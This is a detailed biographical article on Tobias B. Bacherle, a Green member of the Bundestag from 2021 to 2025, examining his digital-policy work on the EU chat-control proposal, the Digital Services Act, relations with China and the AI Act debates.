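# Tobias B. Bacherle: Green member of the German Bundestag for digital policy, 2021–2025

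## From the Sindelfingen town council to the Bundestag's digital committee, 2014–2021

Tobias B. Bacherle is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens from Sindelfingen, an industrial town near Stuttgart in Baden-Württemberg. He served in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of Germany's federal parliament, from 2021 until he lost his seat in 2025. He coordinated the Green group's work on the Committee on Digital Affairs and was also a full member of the Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to the group's brochure *Uns geht's ums Ganze*, no other Green was a full member of both committees.

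That combination is the main reason his record is of interest. During his one term, the European Union finished its laws on online platforms (the Digital Services Act) and artificial intelligence (the AI Act), and its governments argued over a proposal to search private messages for child abuse material. Bacherle treated all three as questions of foreign policy and human rights as well as domestic regulation.

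### Local politics and the Green Youth

Bacherle, born in nearby Herrenberg in 1994, grew up in Sindelfingen and studied political science and media studies at the University of Tübingen. He won a seat on the Sindelfingen town council in 2014 and was its youngest member according to *Tobias Bacherle*, a speaker biography from the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. He led the council's Green group from 2019 to 2021. He seems to have kept his seat for a while after moving to Berlin, since *Tobias Bacherle*, a later biography from the Greens' Heinrich Böll Foundation, lists him as a councillor from 2014 to 2022.

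The most detailed account of Bacherle's party career is the CV he attached to *BTW42 Tobias B. Bacherle*, his application in spring 2021 for a place on the Greens' list of Bundestag candidates. He was a spokesperson for the Green Youth, the party's youth organisation, in the district of Böblingen in 2014 and 2015, and sat on the Green Youth's state executive from 2016 to 2019. From 2016 to 2020 he was a delegate to the party's federal working group on culture. In 2019 he became a political adviser to Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament. According to the Böll Foundation, he also worked for a member of a state parliament and as a freelance campaigner and graphic designer. The sample ballot for the 2021 election published by Gemeinde Bondorf, a municipality in the constituency, lists him only as a student.

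None of these posts was in digital policy. In March 2023, Bacherle explained how he came to the subject in an interview with the American editor Justin Hendrix (2023), *A Conversation with Tobias Bacherle*. His district is home to a large Mercedes-Benz factory as well as IBM and HP Enterprise, and IBM chose its old campus in Ehningen for its first quantum computer in Europe. Industry in the south-west therefore had to give up fossil fuels and digitalise at the same time, which he said was one reason he entered the field. The other was a concern for free speech and privacy. He argued that people need some privacy to develop their own thoughts, and that democratic debate depends on their being able to do so.

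This is a politician's own account, given about a year and a half into the job, but his 2021 application supports much of it. Bacherle opened the application with decarbonisation and digitalisation as the two pressures on the region's industry, though his example was the combustion engine and he mentioned neither IBM nor quantum computing. He was already making specific arguments about rights. He attacked the Network Enforcement Act, a 2017 German law that obliged large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. He argued that it had failed against online hatred and that authoritarian states used it as a model and a justification for their own censorship laws. He also objected to EU interior ministers again raising the idea of banning encryption. He wrote this before he joined the committee, and more than a year before the European Commission published the proposal on private messages that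 would take up much of his term.

### Two votes in Böblingen

Bacherle stood in the constituency of Böblingen, which includes Sindelfingen, in 2017 and 2021. He lost both times to Marc Biadacz of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), but still entered the Bundestag in 2021 because each voter in a German federal election has two votes.

With the first vote, voters choose a person to represent their constituency. There were 299 constituencies in 2021, and the candidate with the most first votes in each won the seat, even with well under half of the total. With the second vote, they choose a party's state list, which ranks its candidates in one German state. The second votes decided how many seats each party received overall, provided that it won at least 5 per cent of second votes nationwide or at least three constituencies. Parties of national minorities were exempt from this threshold. Each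 party's seats were then divided among its state lists. The constituencies a party had won in a state counted towards its total there, and the remaining seats went to the candidates on its list in order, skipping anyone who had already won a constituency.

Under the 2021 rules, a party that won more constituencies in a state than its second votes justified kept the surplus seats, and the other parties received extra seats to restore most of the balance. A constituency winner was therefore sure of a seat, and the chamber grew well beyond its nominal 598 members.

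The five leading candidates in Böblingen in 2021 were:

| Candidate | Party | First votes | Share of first votes | Party's share of second votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Biadacz | CDU | 57,504 | 29.7% | 26.1% |
| Jasmina Hostert | Social Democrats | 40,844 | 21.1% | 20.6% |
| Florian Toncar | Free Democrats | 32,184 | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Tobias Bacherle | Greens | 30,211 | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Markus Frohnmaier | AfD | 16,175 | 8.3% | 8.7% |

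Bacherle came fourth, more than 27,000 votes behind Biadacz. He improved on his 2017 result, when he also came fourth, with 23,206 votes (11.9 per cent). He was not close to winning the constituency in either year, so his chances of a seat depended on the party list.

Bacherle applied for place 14 on the state list with the backing of the Green Youth in Baden-Württemberg, which had made him its lead candidate. The state party drew up the list at an online conference on 10 and 11 April 2021, and on the second day the Sindelfingen Greens announced that he had won place 14. Some older biographies put him tenth, but the announcement is better evidence because it dates from the conference itself and matches the place he had applied for.

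Fourteenth place on the Green list was enough to win Bacherle a seat. The Greens nearly doubled their seats in the election, to 118, and Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Bundestagsfraktion list 18 members from Baden-Württemberg. Hostert, Toncar and Frohnmaier also won seats through their parties' lists, so all five candidates in the table entered the Bundestag. List members have the same standing as constituency winners, as the Bundestag explained in an older guide to its work. Bacherle and Biadacz both joined the Committee on Digital Affairs. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 22. Sitzung* (2022), the transcript of a committee hearing, lists both as full members.

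### Coordinator, not chair

After the election, in December 2021, the Greens formed a federal coalition with the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, known as the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colours. The Green Annalena Baerbock became foreign minister. The Free Democrats took the ministry for digital affairs and transport, and the Social Democrats took the interior ministry, so the Greens' partners ran the two ministries that mattered most to Bacherle's committee work.

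The Bundestag set up its committees that same month. The parliamentary groups' joint motion, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung von Ausschüssen* (2021), gave the Committee on Foreign Affairs 46 seats. The Committee on Digital Affairs had 34 full members by November 2022, five of them Greens. Bacherle was a full member of both and a deputy member of the Committee on European Union Affairs. According to a Bundestag guide to its committees, a deputy may vote only when standing in for an absent colleague from the same group.

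He also held several posts concerned with foreign relations. The Internet Governance Forum lists him as vice-chair of the parliamentary group for relations with the Maghreb states of North Africa and as a member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Union for the Mediterranean, which brings together parliamentarians from the EU and its Mediterranean neighbours. He was also a deputy member of NATO's Parliamentary Assembly and, according to the speakers' list for the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Parliamentary Track* (2024), a full member by December 2024. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, he was the Green group's rapporteur for North Africa, East Asia and transatlantic relations, which meant following these subjects for his colleagues.

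His most important office was coordinator (*Obmann*) on the digital committee. Each parliamentary group names one coordinator for every committee. The coordinators meet the chair outside the formal sittings to negotiate the agenda, the timing of hearings and the choice of outside experts. Within their own group, they organise the committee work and make sure enough members turn up to vote.

A hearing on digitalisation and sustainability on 28 November 2022 illustrates what there is to negotiate. The committee had invited eight experts, and the groups had supplied a list of questions in advance. Each expert was to speak for about five minutes, then each group had five minutes for questions and answers, starting with the largest group. The chair opened and ran the hearing. Coordinators have their influence earlier, when the groups decide what the committee will discuss and whom it will hear.

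In a governing party, the coordinator also has to keep the coalition partners' support. The Bundestag group of Bündnis 90/Die Grünen describes the routine of a sitting week, of which there are about 22 a year. On Tuesday morning, the Greens on a committee meet as a working group to draft motions and decide on changes to bills, always in consultation with the corresponding working groups of the other two coalition parties. On Tuesday afternoon, the whole Green group decides on its initiatives and its speakers for the plenary debates. The committees begin their work on Wednesday.

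Tabea Rößner, also a Green, chaired the digital committee. Progressive Governance's *Tobias Bacherle* (2022), a conference biography, wrongly names Bacherle as chair, which is one of two mistakes about his role that have circulated. Rößner was leading the committee on 16 February 2022, when a photographer took the picture catalogued as the Bundestag's *Ausschusssitzung* (2022), and she chaired the November hearing. A guest from the European Commission was still addressing her as chair on 29 January 2025, in a transcript from the Bundestag (2025). The mistake about the chair probably comes from the word *Obmann*, which has no exact English equivalent and is often translated in dictionaries as "chairman".

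The other, smaller mistake is in *TikTok is absurdly cool*, an interview about a trip to China, in which the coding school 42 Heilbronn introduced him as "spokesperson on the Digital Committee". That works as a loose description, since a coordinator often speaks for his group, but the Greens use spokesperson as a formal title for the person who represents them on a subject, and their spokesman for digital affairs was Maik Außendorf. The third edition of the brochure by Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Bundestagsfraktion lists no spokesperson's title for Bacherle and no separate portfolio for cyber policy under any member. That edition is undated, so he could have held such a title for part of the term, but there is no sign that he did.

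### How the Bundestag can influence an EU law

Most of the legislation that occupied Bacherle came from Brussels, where the Bundestag has no vote. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law and sends it to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each works out its own version. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission, usually behind closed doors, in talks known as the trilogue. Both the Parliament and the Council must approve any compromise they reach.

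The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 per cent of the population between them can block a law. Germany, with almost a fifth of the EU's population, cannot block a law alone but needs relatively few allies to do so. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because it does not count towards the majority.

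Each government decides how to use its vote, and in Germany the responsible ministry leads the negotiations. The Bundestag can try to bind it, at least loosely, through Article 23 of the Basic Law, the German constitution. Under this article, the government must inform the Bundestag about EU matters fully and as early as possible, and let it state an opinion before the government helps make an EU law. The government must then take that opinion into account in the negotiations.

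A separate statute on cooperation between government and parliament strengthens this duty. The government has to base its negotiating position on the Bundestag's Article 23 opinion. If it cannot get one of the main points accepted, it must declare a parliamentary reservation in the Council and try to reach agreement with the Bundestag before the final decision. It may still depart from the opinion for important reasons of foreign or European policy, but it then has to explain why.

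Its value also depends on timing. The Bundestag's *Mitteilung* (2022) lists the Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act on the digital committee's agenda for 14 December 2022, with a law professor as guest. The EU had already adopted the law in October, so the committee could discuss how Germany should apply it, but an opinion could no longer change the text.

The other condition is a majority, because the Bundestag adopts an opinion by vote. The 2021 coalition agreement committed the three governing parties to voting together, so Bacherle and the Greens had to persuade the Social Democrats before they could constrain a Social Democratic interior minister, and the Free Democrats before they could constrain a Free Democratic digital minister.

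## The dispute over scanning private messages, 2022–2024

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online. Critics called it "chat control" because it could require messaging services to scan users' private messages. Bacherle accepted the aim but opposed the scanning requirement, which he saw as a danger to people far outside Europe.

### What the Commission proposed

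EU privacy rules generally forbid providers from reading private electronic messages. A temporary 2021 regulation exempted companies that chose to search for abuse material, and it was due to expire in August 2024. Under the new proposal, providers would first have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services. If that was not enough, a court or independent authority could issue a detection order requiring the provider to search. *Überwachung privater Kommunikation verhindern*, a later Green motion by Dillschneider, von Notz and colleagues, explains that an order could also cover private cloud storage such as Apple's iCloud. A new EU centre would receive providers' reports.

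The search could cover known images of abuse, new images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child with sexual intent. Some of these are much harder to detect than others, according to *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung „Chatkontrolle“ im Ausschuss für Digitales im Deutschen Bundestag* (2023) by Martin Steinebach, who develops such detectors at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology.

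To detect known images, software computes a short code, or hash, from each picture and looks it up in a database. One simple method shrinks the picture to a 16-by-16 grid and records whether each square is brighter than the median, producing a 256-bit code. The comparison allows a few bits to differ, so a resized or compressed copy still matches. New images are not in the database, so a machine-learning program has to classify them based on its training examples. Detecting grooming requires interpreting conversations, often from very short texts, and Steinebach regarded that as still a matter for research.

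With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The provider's server passes on data it cannot decipher, so the provider cannot search the messages there. The Commission's draft prescribed no particular technology, but a provider of an encrypted messenger could obey an order only through client-side scanning, which checks messages on the user's own device, normally before encryption. This leaves the encryption mathematically intact, but a message is no longer confidential if software on the phone can report it.

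### The case for detection

The best argument for the proposal is that the police rely heavily on companies' reports to learn of these crimes. Markus Hartmann, who heads a cybercrime prosecution unit in North Rhine-Westphalia, told the digital committee on 1 March 2023 that most offences take place on ordinary messengers, chat platforms and file hosts rather than on the darknet. A very high number of German investigations begin with reports from outside Europe, and those reports depend on companies that choose to search. The *Wortprotokoll der 30. Sitzung* (2023), the Bundestag's transcript of the hearing, includes a Commission figure that one company, which one expert thought was the Facebook group, supplied almost 95 per cent of reports in 2020. If that company stopped searching, the police would lose most of their leads, and they may have no other way of learning about a child abused at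 home.

Joachim Türk of the Kinderschutzbund, a German child protection association, added that matching known images is almost 100 per cent reliable and that investigators usually find new material close to old material. A match on a picture that has circulated for years can therefore lead to a child who is in danger now.

None of the seven invited experts, including Hartmann and Türk, supported the draft as a whole. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the Free Democrats said he had never heard such agreement at a hearing. The agreement is weaker evidence against the draft than it sounds, because the parliamentary groups choose the experts, and several represented organisations campaigning against the proposal. Hartmann's and Türk's testimony is stronger evidence, since both wanted some kind of detection.

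### Bacherle's argument and the evidence

Bacherle made his case at length in the interview with Hendrix, published just over two weeks after the hearing. He called the proposal a "Trojan horse" that used a cause nobody could oppose to bring in a technology with many other uses.

He began with the people who need encryption, including opposition politicians and human rights activists, but also victims of abuse, who may want to speak to a lawyer before the police get involved. Testimony at the hearing offered good support for his argument. Türk described confidential communication as one of children's own rights. Gerhard Schabhüser of the federal cybersecurity agency said that scanning software would give attackers another way into a phone. Hartmann said that compromised encryption amounts to no encryption, and that encryption seriously obstructs only a small minority of abuse investigations,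 because most offenders do not use it. That share may have grown since Facebook's Messenger began to encrypt by default in December 2023, after he spoke.

Bacherle then argued that authoritarian states would copy the technology and use it to search for political content instead of abuse. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, said at the hearing that companies would build one product for the whole world and that authoritarian governments would receive it "surveillance ready". Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, cited China as a precedent, saying it had made companies install copyright filters and then used them to remove political criticism.

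The risk is real, but Bacherle overstated Europe's part in inventing the technology. Apple had announced its own client-side scanning system in 2021 and later withdrew it. A European law would mainly have put such software on hundreds of millions of phones and made it look respectable. He also described scanners as looking for "buzzwords" and topics, which fits the search for grooming better than the matching of known images. But image matching can also serve other purposes, because whoever runs the database decides what it contains, and outsiders cannot reconstruct the pictures from their codes.

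Bacherle, who followed North Africa for his group, then turned to Europe's credibility. He said he would not know how to ask the Egyptian government to stop imprisoning people for private messages if it could reply that it was using Europe's own invention. He had applied the same reasoning in 2021 to Germany's law on illegal posts. Kelber also expected authoritarian governments to cite Europe as an excuse. But nobody at the hearing offered evidence that European restraint changes how such governments behave, and Egypt was already imprisoning people for their messages without a European law to cite. The argument holds for what Germany could credibly demand, but is much less certain as a prediction of what Egypt would do.

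His most practical objection was that the police already have more reports than they can work through. Here the arithmetic of false alarms matters. Eickstädt (2023), in *Stellungnahme an den Ausschuss für Digitales zur CSA-Verordnung (“Chatkontrolle”)*, the written evidence of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, worked through an example for unknown images:

1,000,000 images × 1% error rate = 10,000 false reports

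At the hearing, Elina Eickstädt applied the same rate to a billion messages a day and got 10 million false alarms a day. The number is so large because almost all private images are innocent. If 100 of the million images did show abuse and the program found 90 of them, it would produce about 10,090 reports, and fewer than one in a hundred would be correct.

The assumed error rate of one per cent was generous. Steinebach put typical error rates for unknown images at around 10 per cent and mentioned a system developed with the Brazilian police that found 84 per cent of the relevant images with 5 per cent false alarms. Waiting until a user had triggered several alarms would not help much either. At one false alarm per thousand messages, an innocent person who receives 10,000 messages can expect ten false alarms, so a threshold of ten would still get that person reported more often than not.

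The example does not apply to known images, where errors are far rarer. These made up roughly three quarters or more of what Facebook detected. Staff at the provider or the EU centre would also sort the reports before the police saw them, so ten thousand false reports would lead to fewer than ten thousand investigations. The staff would still be looking at thousands of strangers' private pictures.

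Jakubowska said that police forces across Europe lacked money, staff and training, and that the Dutch police had said they could not handle the expected reports of grooming. Türk reported that minors were the suspects in almost half of the German distribution cases that began with a scan. Bacherle's point about overload was therefore sound for new images and grooming, but weaker for known images.

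He instead proposed giving investigators more staff and better equipment, including for tracing payments, and making it easier for users to report crimes. Hartmann agreed that strengthening the police and prosecutors was a better and less intrusive remedy than breaking into encrypted messages. But he considered hash matching on providers' servers acceptable and wanted police and prosecutors to work from the results. Türk, too, wanted to extend the temporary permission for voluntary scanning while the EU set up its centre, although he rejected searching everyone's chats without suspicion.

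Bacherle held that "no private communication should be scanned", encrypted or not. Kelber also objected to scanning unencrypted messages, and concluded in his written statement that the draft was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Felix Reda of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, argued that people who do not know how to encrypt have the same right to privacy as those who do. Scanning unencrypted messages was the main disagreement between Bacherle and the experts who favoured some detection. Better policing would not replace the leads from voluntary scanning, at least not immediately, and he did not explain what would.

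According to the Bundestag transcript, he used his time as the Greens' questioner to ask Jakubowska how other parliaments saw the proposal, whether a clear German position would win further support ("undoubtedly", she replied), and what compulsory age checks would do to anonymity. In the second round he asked Kelber about the danger to whistleblowers and opposition members abroad, Eickstädt about technical help for children that respects their rights, and Jakubowska about police capacity. He did not question Hartmann, Türk or Steinebach. His questions did more to support the case for German opposition to the proposal than to test his own view.

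### A coalition without a common position

The 2021 coalition agreement rejected measures to scan private communication, a passage that ChatkontrolleSTOPPEN! (2023), an alliance of campaign groups, later quoted to the government. In 2022, the government sent the Commission 61 questions, many of them pointed. Reuter and Meister published them in full in *Bundesregierung löchert EU-Kommission mit kritischen Fragen*. But the interior ministry under the Social Democrat Nancy Faeser led the negotiations, and Bacherle thought that interior ministries had an interest of their own. In 2020, the EU's interior ministers had called for a way around encryption.

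The Greens tried to bind the ministry with an Article 23 opinion of the Bundestag. Bacherle said their draft, which leaked in 2022, left the government much room to negotiate and ruled out only the worst points, such as client-side scanning. In March 2023 he said the draft was "politically stuck" because the Social Democrats had to back their minister and the subject had become mixed up with a quarrel over data retention, the storage of everyone's connection data for the police. The coalition agreement favoured narrower methods, such as freezing a suspect's data or identifying a suspect at the next login.

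This is one side's explanation, but it fits what happened at the hearing. The Social Democrats Anna Kassautzki and Carmen Wegge asked questions about as critical as Bacherle's, so the obstacle seems to have been loyalty to the minister more than disagreement among the specialists. By then there was also little dispute left about client-side scanning, which Reda understood the whole government now rejected. According to Bacherle, Faeser was moving towards scanning private data stored online instead, and nobody had defined what that covered.

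The opposition party Die Linke proposed its own Article 23 opinion, but the Greens could not simply support it because the coalition parties had promised to vote together. On 5 April 2023, the federal government issued a position that welcomed the Commission's draft as a common European approach (Bundesregierung, 2023). The Greens and Free Democrats still wanted Germany to vote against the draft, according to the left-wing weekly Jungle World. Faeser distanced herself from the version before the Council only in 2024. There is no sign that the Bundestag adopted the Greens' text before the coalition broke up.

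### Could Germany and its allies block the law?

Bacherle expected that a clear German refusal would settle the matter. Austria's parliament had already forbidden its government to agree to the proposal as it stood, and he thought that "a few more states" would follow. Reda said at the hearing that if Germany joined Austria and the Netherlands, they would need only one more large or medium-sized state to block the proposal.

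On population figures for the start of 2023, the Council's threshold of four states and more than 35 per cent gives roughly these results:

| States not voting in favour | Share of EU population | Blocks the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Austria | 20.8% | No |
| Germany, Austria, Netherlands | 24.8% | No |
| Germany, Austria, Netherlands, Poland | 33.0% | No |
| Germany, Austria, Netherlands, Poland, Czechia | 35.4% | Yes |
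| Germany, Austria, Netherlands, Spain | 35.5% | Yes |
| Austria, Netherlands, Poland, Czechia, France | 31.8% | No |

Bacherle was right that a few states would do, provided they were large enough. Luxembourg, Estonia and Slovenia together would have added less than one percentage point. Reda's estimate was slightly optimistic, since the fourth state had to be Spain, Italy or France, and Poland would not have been enough. The quarrel in Berlin mattered so much because, as the last row shows, even France could not have completed that group of opponents with Germany in favour. They would still have needed, for example, both Belgium and Portugal.

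### The Belgian compromise

In June 2024, Belgium, which then chaired the Council's meetings, made a last attempt at agreement. Its text limited scanning to images and videos but still covered encrypted services, and a vote was possible on 19 June. In *Open Letter*, published by his Green colleague Khan, Bacherle and 36 other signatories asked the governments to reject the text. His name is second on the list, and only the names after the first seven are in alphabetical order, so he was probably one of the initiators.

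The signatories argued that calling the method "upload moderation" did not change what it was, and that the European Court of Justice would probably strike it down. They repeated several points from his interview, including the risk of giving authoritarian states a blueprint and the needs of victims who cannot trust their local police. They also supported the planned EU centre and asked for more resources for investigators.

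The signatories came from five countries and several party families. They included six Free Democrats from the Bundestag but no German Social Democrats. The coalition partners still had no common public position more than two years after the Commission's proposal.

### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

The Council did not adopt the Belgian text. In October 2025 the Greens, by then in opposition, again proposed an Article 23 opinion, and Dillschneider and colleagues noted that the governments still had no common position. The conservative-led government that followed the traffic-light coalition also opposed searches without suspicion. Jens Spahn, leader of the conservative group in the Bundestag, ruled them out, as heise online reported in *Spahn*.

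On 26 November 2025, the Council finally agreed on a negotiating position that dropped the general duty to scan. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who feared that services would still be pressured to scan "voluntarily".

Bacherle's forecasts had proved fairly accurate by then. He had expected the European Parliament to oppose client-side scanning strongly, and in November 2023 it did. He had said that without a firm German position the EU would struggle to finish before the European elections of 2024, and it missed that deadline by years. He was also right that opposition in the Council could remove compulsory scanning, although this took until 2025 and happened without the Bundestag opinion he had wanted. The more hopeful of his two scenarios, a slimmed-down law by the end of 2023, did not happen because it depended on Germany taking a clear position,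 which it never did.

He did not foresee that voluntary scanning would become the main dispute. The temporary permission for it lapsed, and in July 2026 the EU restored it until April 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo use the permission. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported that the Council and the Commission wanted to make the permission permanent in the trilogue, while the Parliament wanted compulsory searches of suspects only. A round of talks at the end of September brought no agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026).

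By December, even the exclusion of encrypted content was unsettled again. On 1 December, the anoni.net community (2026) noted in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* that the negotiators had provisionally excluded such content. A day later, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, now chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning after all. Germany's interior ministry, again at odds with domestic critics of scanning, supported voluntary searches without suspicion.

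Child protection groups, by contrast, were pressing for the law. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement, according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026). The negotiators planned to conclude on 8 December 2026, more than four and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

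## Platforms, China and the EU's AI Act, 2023–2024

Bacherle's warning that authoritarian governments would copy chat control came from a habit of asking of digital rules "who might copy that". He told Hendrix in March 2023 that he had developed this habit by working on both foreign and digital policy. Small countries that cannot impose their own rules on large technology companies also look for laws to follow, and Bacherle wanted Europe to offer them good ones.

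### Platforms and the United States

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bacherle thought Americans were right to put some hope in the law, mainly because it forces these companies to publish reports and to let authorities and researchers examine their algorithms, at least in part. He cared more about how a platform distributes a post, and whether readers see it in context and can trust that it is authentic, than about its content. He overstated the law when he said that it forbids discriminatory algorithms and leaves the company to disprove an accusation. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risk of discrimination, but the law contains no general ban on discriminatory algorithms.

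The main weakness he saw was that most checks come only afterwards, so regulators might take a year or two to prove a violation and then impose a high fine. His estimate was about right for X, the former Twitter. The Commission opened proceedings against it in December 2023 and two years later imposed its first fine under the law, 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. Bacherle had already doubted in March 2023 that Twitter would comply fully. He also thought it should have paid high fines under the Network Enforcement Act, which he disliked but wanted the authorities to enforce for as long as it applied.

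Technology was also moving faster than legislation, which posed another problem. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three days before the interview appeared, and Bacherle said the Digital Services Act would not fully cover it or deepfakes. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, made the same criticism more precisely at the digital committee's hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), he said the act applies once someone posts a generated text or image on a platform, but not to the model that produced it. He suggested that registered organisations test the models and report dangerous answers, such as instructions for a biological weapon, to the developers, who would have to fix them quickly.

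Bacherle also wanted more agreement with the United States. He supported the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and officials founded in 2021 that gave parliamentarians no role, but thought the two sides had to decide what it was for. He thought officials could exchange ideas behind closed doors, provided that politicians settled the controversial questions elsewhere, but that any negotiations had to be more open. He feared a repeat of TTIP, the planned transatlantic trade agreement, whose talks had drawn little attention until they suddenly became controversial. He also wanted data privacy on the agenda, because US authorities could demand Europeans' data that Europe's highest court wanted to protect. The controversy he feared never came, mostly because the council lost its importance. Its sixth meeting, in April 2024, was the last before Donald Trump returned to office.

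### What he took from China

Bacherle travelled to China with Foreign Minister Baerbock in early 2023 and described his conclusions in the interview with 42 Heilbronn. The interview is undated, but it mentions Twitter's new name, X, so it appeared in July 2023 or later. He thought Germany could keep up in top research, such as quantum computing, but had trouble turning it into products for a large market.

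One reason he gave was technical standards. German engineers had helped write the world's industrial standards for decades, which allowed small family firms to sell specialised parts everywhere, but in digital technology Germany had mostly adopted other countries' standards. China had spent years placing its people in the international standards bodies to pursue political aims, and ignored the results when it did not get its way. His only example was a complaint from the car industry that Chinese bus lanes are five centimetres too narrow for European buses. This shows how a small difference can close a market, but it is not evidence of Chinese influence in the standards bodies.

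Bacherle wanted to keep Chinese suppliers such as the network equipment maker Huawei out of the sensitive core of the mobile network, but he did not ask for a complete ban. His reasons were that Chinese telecommunications companies must pass on information if the state tells them to, and that some components might be able to paralyse a network. The German government later took a similar position, agreeing with the network operators in July 2024 that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026.

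Bacherle called TikTok an "absurdly good product" in "absurdly irresponsible hands". He thought it had the best algorithm of any app, but its lobbyists answered every European concern with some version of "if we absolutely have to". He thought all large platforms, not only Chinese ones, could influence public opinion without users knowing why an algorithm promotes one post and buries another. For all of them, he wanted more transparency, more control and a variety of owners. He also hoped the US debate over TikTok would help Americans understand the questions Europeans had been asking about American platforms for years.

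He saw data as Europe's greatest disadvantage in AI. AI systems need large amounts of well-prepared data, and balanced samples to find and reduce bias. Chinese companies whose apps cover everything from chat to payment can collect data on a scale that Europe's fragmented market does not allow. Bacherle did not want to copy them, because an app like WeChat makes surveillance easy. He wanted companies and citizens to share data under rules they could trust.

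The EU's Data Act, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and which has applied since September 2025, was the first step. It gives users of connected devices a right to obtain and share the data they generate. A farmer, for example, could use data from their machines to check a seed producer's advice. Bacherle told Hendrix that such data "somehow belong" to the user, but the law does not grant ownership. As a second step, he proposed data trustees. People could tell a trustee once that universities may use their travel or medical data for research, instead of answering every request themselves. He admitted that small companies had good reason to hesitate, because shared data might show that the production chain could do without them.

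### Two open questions in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them worse for it (social scoring). High-risk uses, for example in recruitment, credit or policing, are legal but come with duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Transparency rules apply to some other systems, such as chatbots, which must tell people they are talking to a machine. Most uses carry no new duties.

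Foundation models fit this design badly because one model can have many uses, from writing a birthday card to helping reject a job applicant. The Commission's original draft had no rules for them. In December 2022 the Council proposed leaving the details to the Commission, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on developers.

The experts at the hearing in May disagreed about how much a developer can be held responsible for. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha, compared the draft to making computer manufacturers responsible for nasty letters typed on their machines. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford compared the model to clay. The potter decides whether it becomes a vase or an ashtray, but the supplier must make sure it is not poisonous. Wachter's comparison fits problems such as biased training data better, since they affect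 every product built on the model. Andrulis had a point about misuse, which a developer can only partly foresee. Hacker proposed a middle course, with minimum standards for all models and most duties at the level of the application. He warned that Google and Microsoft could bear the fixed costs of compliance far more easily than small European companies.

The Bundestag transcript records no contribution from Bacherle. Tabea Rößner asked all the Greens' questions, including whether the AI Act could vary providers' duties by size, as the Digital Services Act does.

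Remote biometric identification was the other open question. The Council wanted to let the police use live identification in public places in certain cases. The Parliament wanted to ban live identification completely and allow retrospective identification only for serious crimes and with a court's approval. The traffic-light parties' 2021 coalition agreement had gone further, calling for an EU ban on biometric recognition in public spaces.

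### The debate of 13 October 2023

The Bundestag debated both questions during the trilogue, prompted by two opposition motions from July. One came from the AfD and the other, *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), from the conservative CDU/CSU-Fraktion. The conservatives wanted a narrower definition of AI and documentation duties only for very large developers of foundation models, according to the Bundestag's official summary, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). Their speaker Ronja Kemmer said that well-known AI companies would leave Europe if the EU went too far.

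Reinhard Brandl, also of the CDU/CSU, said that 73 per cent of large language models came from the United States, 15 per cent from China and 12 per cent from the rest of the world, including Europe. He would rather increase that 12 per cent than regulate it perfectly. But the AI Act also covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, so Europe's small share is not an argument against having rules. The better conservative argument was that the rules would create costs and uncertainty for small companies.

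The government wanted lighter rules for foundation models as well. In the debate transcribed in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2023), Michael Theurer of the Free Democrats, from the digital ministry, said that foundation models should be subject only to self-regulation. Franziska Brantner, a Green from the economics ministry, specified "binding" self-regulation, with legal duties for applications according to risk. But Rößner welcomed the Parliament's decision to include generative AI in the law. Kemmer called out to Brantner that the Greens should sort this out among themselves.

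Bacherle, who spoke last, called AI a huge opportunity that could also disrupt society and the economy, and said there was nothing bad about such change if politicians helped to shape it. He then described the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, which had ended the day before. He said representatives of small countries had told the forum they expected little from the United States and hoped Europe would solve the problem for them. Others had said no international organisation would be as fast as the EU.

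His question about who might copy a law had become an argument for passing one. The prediction about speed was narrowly correct, if one counts binding rules. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force. It is harder to say how many small countries will follow the EU, because the hopes delegates express at a conference are weak evidence of what their parliaments will pass.

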